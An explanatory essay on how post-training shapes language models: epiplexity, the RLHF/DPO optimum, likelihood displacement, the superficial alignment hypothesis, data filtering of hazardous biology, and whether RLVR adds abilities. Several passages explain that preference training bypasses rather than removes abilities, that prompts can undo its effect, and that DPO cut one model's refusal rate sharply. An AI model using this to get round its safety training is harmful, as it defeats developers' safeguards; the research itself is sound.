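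The two conclusions are compatible because Shannon's measure doesn't account for how much computation is needed. It assumes an observer who works out every consequence of the data at once. Turing identified the same assumption behind the belief that machines can't surprise us.

Finzi and colleagues propose measures for an observer with limited computing time. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P* that minimises

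|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits. The other term is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data exactly, given the program. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer can find in the time allowed. The remaining bits are its time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data still looks.

For a million fair coin tosses, the best program is very short because it only has to give each side a probability of one half, but a million bits are still needed to record the outcomes. A long string of alternating zeros and ones also needs only a short program, and almost no further bits. Epiplexity is high only when a long program predicts the data well enough to save more bits than its extra length adds.

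On these measures, a deterministic computation can add information. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast algorithm can tell from truly random bits. A million-bit sequence from a 256-bit seed has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. This added information is only apparent randomness, and the sequence's epiplexity stays close to zero.

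To look for added structure, Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The first row always determines the final one, so its Shannon entropy given the first row and the rule is zero. The results for three rules were very different:

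| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | The model kept improving with more computation | High | Medium |

Time-bounded entropy can also depend on the order of the data, although total Shannon entropy does not. For example, computing the product of two primes is easy, but finding the primes from their product is hard.

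A model can also learn a method that the program behind its training data never used. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from random tables of next-symbol probabilities, and showed a model each sequence with part of its table. The generating program only had to read the table, but the model also learned to estimate the hidden entries from the symbols it had already processed. Its predictions became as accurate as theory allows for a method that combines the visible entries with these estimates.

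The theorems about pseudorandom sequences and the order of data depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, or on tools built from them. Cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Even if they exist, the theorem that data with high epiplexity exists guarantees only that epiplexity can grow very slowly, with the logarithm of the data's size. The theorems also compare whole classes of fast and slow algorithms as problems grow, so they give no exact figure for a particular LLM.

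The experimental values are estimates, since nobody can search every possible program. Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks instead. Their simpler method measures the area under the training-loss curve above its final level. They acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. It typically gives values several times higher than their more careful method, but the two rank datasets in mostly the same order.

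Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the observer receives the simulator's code. High epiplexity doesn't make the structure useful, either. A model that has learned the patterns of rule 54 has extracted real information from a deterministic process, but that information may not help with the task someone wants done.

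## What preference training changes and what it leaves in place

Unlike prompting and retrieval, preference training changes the model's weights, so it affects every later conversation. A prompt or a retrieved document has no effect once it leaves the context. Preference training is therefore the most plausible candidate of the three for a lasting limit on what a model can output.

### The objective and its optimum

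In RLHF, the developer tries to raise the reward of the model's answers without letting the model drift too far from where it started. The starting point is the reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the reference model's probability. The developer adjusts π to maximise

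E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of answers sampled from π, and β is a positive number that determines how heavily drift counts against the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where the sum runs over all answers. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive if they differ anywhere. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an answer that has a probability of exactly zero under the reference model.

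Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the distribution that maximises this objective. For a single prompt, with x left out of the notation, the steps are:

1. Since r(y) = β ln exp(r(y)/β), the objective equals −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
2. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing each term by Z gives probabilities that add up to 1: π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
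3. Replacing the denominator in step 1 by Z × π*(y) turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).
4. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π* are the same. The best choice is therefore π = π*.

With the prompt restored, the optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

So perfect training would multiply each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescale the results.

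Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. With β = 0.5, the factors for rewards of 0, 1 and 5 are 1, e² (about 7.39) and e¹⁰ (about 22,026). Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.90, 0.74 and 2.20, and dividing by their sum, 3.84, gives the optimum. The table also shows two other values of β:

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
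|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.23 | Nearly 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.0999 | 0.23 | 0.19 | Nearly 0 |
| C | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.57 | Nearly 1 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, the probability of answer C rises from one in ten thousand to more than half. Answer D has the highest reward, but its probability stays at zero because training multiplies a reference probability of zero. No answer that the reference model can give falls to zero, since exp(r/β) is positive for every finite reward. The optimum therefore has the same support as the reference model, although someone who used both models would get very different answers.

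Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. In the example, A starts out 9,000 times as probable as C, a gap of 9.1 nats. A reward difference of 5 at β = 0.5 counts as 10 nats of evidence for C, so C ends up about 2.4 times as probable as A. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole run instead of a single answer.

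The KL term keeps D's probability at zero. Without it, the optimum would put all the probability on D, the answer with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite cases in translation, dialogue and code generation where training for reward alone made text less fluent and less varied. They argue that collapse would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because people don't want a model that always writes the same text.

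The optimum of preference training can only produce strings that the reference model could already write. This excludes almost nothing, because under plain sampling the reference model gives every string up to the length limit some probability. A real model would give D a tiny probability. If that were one in a billion, the optimum at β = 0.5 would raise it to 11%.

### From the formula to real training

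The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a network can represent only some distributions. Korbak and colleagues mention a target that gives zero probability to every text with a curse word and keeps the probabilities of all other texts in proportion. Softmax can't produce that distribution exactly, but a filter that discards samples with curse words can.

The model also learns from a limited number of answers during training. If RLHF samples 1,000 answers to the prompt in the example, C has less than a 10% chance of appearing at all. If it never appears, nothing rewards it directly, and its probability can rise only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Developers also often stop training well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in practice, using an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the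 model has drifted a set distance.

The reward is an estimate. Korbak and colleagues report that people comparing answers for two RLHF projects agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model trained on such comparisons has errors that further training can exploit.

In the formula, each prompt has its own optimum. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that improves one answer also changes answers that no rater saw. Developers depend on this because they can't collect comparisons for every question a user might ask, but it also means they don't choose most of the changes that training makes.

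DPO makes some of these unchosen changes easy to observe. Rafailov and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A reward difference of 1 then means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time. Solving the formula for the optimum gives each answer's reward in terms of probabilities:

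r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This is convenient, because computing Z would require a sum over every possible answer. DPO can therefore train the model directly on pairs of a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, by minimising

−ln σ(β ln[π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β ln[π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)])

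This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose each starts with a probability of 0.4, and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.02. The loss falls because the preferred answer is now ten times as probable as the rejected one. But the preferred answer is half as likely as before, and the total probability of answers outside the pair has risen from 0.2 to 0.78.

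Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. To isolate it, they trained three open models with DPO on one prompt at a time, where each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement and each answer was a single token. The table shows the preferred token's average probability before training and at its lowest point:

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Change in the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
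|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

In the first row, the probability went to tokens with the same meaning, so the change is harmless. In the other rows, some of the probability went to the opposite answer, mostly when the preferred and rejected tokens were similar in meaning.

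The tokens' vectors explain why. Suppose for simplicity that h is a single number, and w is 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", training increases h. If h rises by 1, the score for "Never" falls by 3 and the score for "No" falls by 2, so the gap between them widens as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises by 2. Because "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, the direction that separates them points towards "Yes".

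Displacement can defeat the purpose of the training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the fall. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test prompts as well as training prompts. So preference training can make an output more likely even though no rater preferred it and it wasn't in the preference data.

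### Changes token by token

A large change in behaviour may depend on a few tokens. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same context, including the tuned model's answer so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token.

The tuned model's chosen token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and one of its top three at 92.2%. Words that carried facts, such as the name of a dog breed, mostly fell where the two models agreed. Tuning mainly changed openings, connecting words and refusals, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. The comparison covered models from 2023, and in two of the three pairs the tuned model had received only supervised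 fine-tuning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% of positions is about sixteen tokens. If the base model gave each of those a probability of 1%, its chance of choosing all sixteen would be 10⁻³², even given the other 184 tokens. An early "cannot" or "Here" can also determine whether the rest is a refusal or a set of instructions. The measurement shows that the base model could usually continue an answer the same way once the tuned model had started it, but not that it would have started it that way.

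Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same effect without training. They gave base models a fixed prompt, a few pages long, with a general instruction and as few as three carefully written example answers. On their own set of 1,000 requests, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat fine-tuned versions of the same models, including Llama-2-70b-chat, which had also been trained with RLHF.

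Later comparisons found that the kind of training affects how much a model changes. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained in mathematical reasoning by reinforcement learning with models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models moved much further from their starting point, with large changes in token rank throughout their answers. *The Imitation Game* (2026), using the method of Lin and colleagues, also found broader changes after supervised fine-tuning. Many were in words such as "requested", "algorithm" and "grid", which suggests that the models learned the wording of their examples along with the task.

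### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues were testing the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after turning a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and later training teaches it which format to use with users. If this is right, preference training determines how a model presents its knowledge and capabilities but adds little to them.

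Critics objected that more post-training (all the training after pretraining) keeps improving results on many tasks, which would be odd if the ability were already complete. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest, counting as superficial whatever a base model gains when only its output layer changes. Those gains were enough to make answers safe and inoffensive, but they left a gap on school mathematics and on questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper concludes that alignment is more than superficial.

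Both sides had left "knowledge" and "superficial" vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a length in bits. The complexity of a task at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on task T

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one if it can call a pretrained model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed prompts and examples using the model itself, so text that the model predicts well adds few bits to the program.

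Without any adaptation, the pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a standard set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph) raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program that small could not teach arithmetic, so nearly all the information needed for those answers must have been in the weights. Some of the gain probably came from getting the model to answer in the expected form.

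They then compared models before and after post-training:

| Model and task | Best score from random weights | Best score after pretraining | Best score after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, school mathematics | 1.1% | 67.6% | Not stated |
| Olmo3-7B, following instructions | 26.6% | 68.5% | Not stated |
| SmolLM3-3B, school mathematics | Not stated | 58.4% | 82.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B, following instructions | Not stated | 49.6% | 70.5% |

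Reaching the best score from a pretrained model could take a very long program. For SmolLM3-3B on mathematics, scores kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. In practice, pretraining had already made a good score possible with a lot of further work, and post-training let a user get one by typing a request.

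This supports a moderate version of the hypothesis. Post-training raised SmolLM3-3B's score from 58.4% to 82.8%, higher than any tested program got from the pretrained model, so the critics were right that a few examples don't bring out everything. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the definition should include the target score, since the last few points on a task may take far more information than the first sixty. They also found that changing only the output layer gave neither short programs nor high scores, which makes that method a weaker test of what is superficial.

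The figures are upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in general. Program length also doesn't measure how hard the program is to find, and even a short prompt can be hard to find. Post-training for both models included training data for the two tasks, which may have made these tasks unusually easy to reach. It also included every stage after pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other stages.

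The results also suggest that preference training does more than restrict a model's output. Lin and colleagues note that a base model may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. Training it to answer properly can increase the number of things an ordinary user gets by asking, even though it makes many other continuations rarer.

### Suppression without removal

Preference training can also make a behaviour seem to disappear. Output alone rarely shows whether the model has lost the ability or only stopped using it, so researchers have studied models' internals. Most of the detailed work is early and used small models.

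Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count particular letters in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count only the letter b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. A model could get these right by counting a's, as it had already learned to do, and adding one. Models often did this when pretraining had included few examples of counting b's. These models failed on strings without the pattern, though the researchers could still read the number of a's from their middle layers. Jain and colleagues call a small addition on top of an intact ability a wrapper. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate sometimes changed the underlying computation as well.

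A repeat of the test used models that wrote short children's stories. The models were pretrained on stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned to stop writing twists. A simple classifier applied to their internal vectors could still detect whether a story contained a twist, and it did so nearly as well as before when fine-tuning used the lower learning rate. It did worse on a comparison model never trained on stories with twists. A reader might not be able to tell a model that avoids twists from one that never learned about them.

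*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) traces how DPO reduces offensive language in GPT-2 medium. An MLP adds up a set of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the context. Some of these vectors raise the scores of insults and swear words. Lee and colleagues created 24,576 pairs of inoffensive and offensive continuations, and stopped training after about 6,000, when loss on held-out pairs stopped improving. Training cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts that tend to draw out abuse.

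The offensive vectors were still there after preference training. Every set of weights pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means no change of direction. Many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the incoming vectors, which lowered the multipliers on the offensive vectors. Lee and colleagues write that the abilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed". Given "You are such a piece of", the trained model continued with "work", but the swear word that had been its first choice before training was still its third.

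In experiments like these, a suppressed ability usually returned much more easily than a model could learn one it had never had.

The formula for the optimum is consistent with this. Suppose raters dislike answers in verse, so that verse has a reward 5 points lower than prose after every prompt. At β = 0.5, training adds 10 nats of evidence against verse, which reduces its odds by a factor of about 22,000. As in the earlier verse example, a prompt can cancel this by including twenty more sentences of verse, each adding half a nat of evidence for verse.

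Real raters would reward verse highly when the user asks for it, so training would make it rarer in some contexts and easier to get in others. In either case, preference training largely determines what a model usually writes and how much effort it takes to get a different answer. This is different from determining whether any prompt can produce a given answer. A developer who observes only that an unwanted answer has stopped appearing has evidence that it is now rarer or harder to get, but very little evidence that no prompt can produce it.

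### Knowledge that was never learned

A developer can also keep a subject out of the pretraining data, so the model has nothing to suppress. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The subject was biology that can serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

The strongest filter removed every document that a keyword list flagged as possibly about the subject, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Another version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that only happened to mention the keywords. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the subject, but O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood further training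 on up to 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining withstood.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested filtering on medicine, removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much compute to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. However, a model trained on biology and chemistry could still work out some medicine from the remaining data.

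Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model against medical text during pretraining, in addition to filtering it out. At one billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was meant to keep, although this trade-off improved with model size. Some of the extra resistance therefore comes from active suppression, which suggests that filtering and suppression can work together when both happen early enough.

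A model that never learned a subject, such as medicine, can still output any sentence about it, because softmax gives every sentence a positive probability. But the model has no good way to tell the true sentences from the false ones. Filtering a subject out of the training data therefore limits what the model can answer reliably much more than it limits what the model can output.

Filtering a subject out of the training data limits a model only as long as the information stays out of its context. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the context, for example through a search tool. An agent that can search the web may therefore answer correctly about a subject that its developer removed from its training data.

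## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judgement used in preference training with an automatic check, so it can reward a solution that no person has written or read. This makes RLVR the kind of training most likely to take a model beyond what it learned from people.

Researchers disagree about how often RLVR adds abilities the base model lacked. Some think it only sharpens a model, making it more reliable at finding solutions it could already find in a realistic number of attempts. Others think it can also expand the set of problems the model can solve in that many attempts. Both sides are discussing the practical reading of the claim about agents, because plain sampling gives some probability to every solution short enough for the model to output. Even if RLVR only sharpens, the content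 reading can still be false. A proof that a base model finds once in ten thousand attempts may be one nobody has written before, and training could make the model find it almost every time.

### How pass@k works

Researchers usually compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, write the score for a benchmark of T problems as the average

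pass@k = (1/T) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

where pᵢ is the probability that a single attempt at problem i succeeds.

Nobody knows the true pᵢ, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard estimator, which Mark Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this error. Suppose a researcher makes n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, and c of them are correct. The estimate is

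1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. Any k of the n independent attempts are themselves k independent attempts, so averaging over all the choices gives the right value on average. With four attempts, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. The simpler method gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.44.

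The number of attempts matters most when successes are rare. For a problem with a success probability of p = 10⁻⁵, the chances are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 256 | 0.26% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A researcher who stops at 256 attempts will almost certainly record this problem as unsolved, although the model can solve it.

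### Why training needs a success

Rare successes cause the same difficulty during training. Many RLVR studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

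If one of eight attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct attempt has an advantage of 2.65, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Such a problem adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

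With a success probability of p = 10⁻⁵ per attempt, only about one in 12,500 groups of eight attempts contains a success. Suppose for simplicity that each success doubles p, halving the expected wait for the next one. The model then needs about 25,000 groups to master the problem, about half of them before the first success. A developer who runs only 1,000 groups will probably see no progress.

But a model uses the same weights for every problem, so success on easier problems can raise p on a hard one it has never solved in training. Much of the disagreement about RLVR is over how large this effect is.

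### Evidence that RLVR only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR at large values of k. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other researchers had already trained using GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from school mathematics to AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

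The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code generation and in mathematics problems with images. In their own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

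A model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had answered correctly. The base model had answered 25 correctly, with at least one sound solution to 24. The trained model had also answered 25 correctly, with sound solutions to 23. Excluding one ambiguous case, the base model had sound solutions to five of six hard AIME problems, and the trained model to four of six.

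Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average value of −ln p over a text's tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. The base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as it predicted the most predictable of its own solutions. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Even at a perplexity of 1.2, a specific 1,000-token solution has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. The test therefore shows that the two models' solutions are similar, but not that the base model will produce a particular solution.

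Reduced randomness doesn't fully explain the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems at large k. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, although the penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's solutions. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, on solutions written by a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k.

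An average can hide which problems a model gains and loses, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, followed each question separately. They gave the model before training and the model after training the same number of attempts, from 256 to 16,384 depending on the comparison. The table shows four of their eight comparisons:

| Trained model | Both solved | Only the trained model solved | Only the starting model solved | Neither solved |
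|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

All eight trained models lost more questions than they gained, but they were often much more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, one trained model was right on the first attempt 96% of the time and its starting model 12%, though both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and the trained model 30%.

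Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, since a model that solves a question about once in 1,000 attempts will succeed in some sets of 1,024 attempts and fail in others. But chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, and ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 3.6 questions for each one it gained.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset with reinforcement learning and, separately, on worked solutions. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning version scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but the version trained on worked solutions scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). Training this model on these problems therefore does not inevitably reduce coverage.

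In some comparisons, it is misleading to call the starting model a "base model". The ProRL models started from a model distilled from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, whose own training included RLVR. If the starting model can solve a problem, that doesn't show that pretraining alone gave it the ability.

In September 2026, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, reported a smaller test in the same direction. They picked 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding but right after RLVR, then sampled the base model 64 times on each:

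| k | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. But these problems were well within its ability, since a random sample was right almost one time in four. The result shows that greedy decoding had understated what the base model could do, and it provides little evidence about problems that a model fails thousands of times.

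Du and colleagues also found that part of the improvement from short training was in how the model presented its answers. They marked answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct both strictly, requiring the correct answer in a set format, and leniently, ignoring the format. They identified internal features that RLVR had strengthened, many of them related to formatting. Strengthening these features directly in the model as it was before RLVR raised its strict score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%, but changed its lenient score only modestly. Another 2,000 steps of RLVR raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%. Studies of short training may therefore miss improvements in reasoning that take longer to appear.

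### Evidence that RLVR can expand what a model solves

Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) in 2025. Its main idea is to train for longer. ProRL uses a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent version of the trained one. In the formula for the optimum, each replacement lets training multiply the odds of a correct answer again. At β = 0.1, one round of ideal training multiplies them by about 22,000. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would reach 18% after one round and more than 99.9% after two. Real training falls short of this, but the calculation shows that a KL penalty doesn't permanently keep the model close to its original probabilities if the reference model is replaced.

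Some of the evidence that ProRL adds abilities comes from tests by Wu and colleagues. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 points, ProRL-1.5B-v1 stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts they tried. Of the 48 questions that only ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved, 39 were outside mathematics. On Olympiad problems that only the ProRL model solved, it also predicted other models' reasoning better than its starting model did. For example, perplexity on Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning fell from 1.65 before training to 1.38 after. These gains are therefore probably not just lucky guesses, but the 48 questions are only 2% of those that ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved.

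Cai and colleagues tried to make hard problems trainable by adding a little help from a teacher model. They used five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained each in three rounds:

1. They sampled up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. The teacher wrote worked solutions to 20 problems, ten that had taken slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that were just out of reach at 256. The model then trained on these solutions.
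3. The model trained with GRPO on a selected range of difficulty, chosen so that many groups would contain a success.

Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across the models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. After the three rounds, the models solved 226 of the 538 problems they had originally failed in all 256 attempts. They also failed 38 problems they could solve before, bringing the total unsolved to 350.

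The results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the main comparison has no version that received only the teacher's solutions. Those solutions are a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand the set of problems a model can solve. There were at most 60 worked solutions, so they can't have contained the answers to hundreds of test problems, but they could have taught the models a more effective way to work.

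Some of the figures also need caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported pass@256 scores imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count of individual problems gives 86. Some scores before training are surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. Wu and colleagues found that a much smaller distilled model solved 93.3% of the same problems, although they allowed 8,192 attempts. Perhaps the testing conditions, such as a limit on answer length, prevented the larger model from using abilities it already had.

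In the same experiment, ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. This gain is not apparent from RLVR's average across all models.

### Combining skills

Researchers can study whether reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities more directly with an artificial task, because they know which skills the model has practised. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment of this kind by Lifan Yuan and colleagues. They first trained models to compute separate functions such as f(x) and g(x), but withheld the combination f(g(x)). With reinforcement learning, the models then learned to combine the functions and could use that skill in new settings.

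Qu repeated the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Applying G first gives 78213 and then 82137, so a model must perform each operation correctly and follow the right order. The problems used sequences of two to four operations, always including both. A program checked every intermediate string, so a lucky guess was very unlikely to be marked correct.

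The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Qu gave copies of each model different supervised training, then the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after GRPO, with the later figures averaged over three runs:

| Training before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
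| F, then 300 combinations | 3% to 38% | 2% to 24% | 9% to 55% |
| F and G separately | 0 to 0 | 0 to 50% | 0 to 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18% to 48% | 63% to 99% | 7% to 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89% to 100% | 99% to 100% | 53% to 97% |

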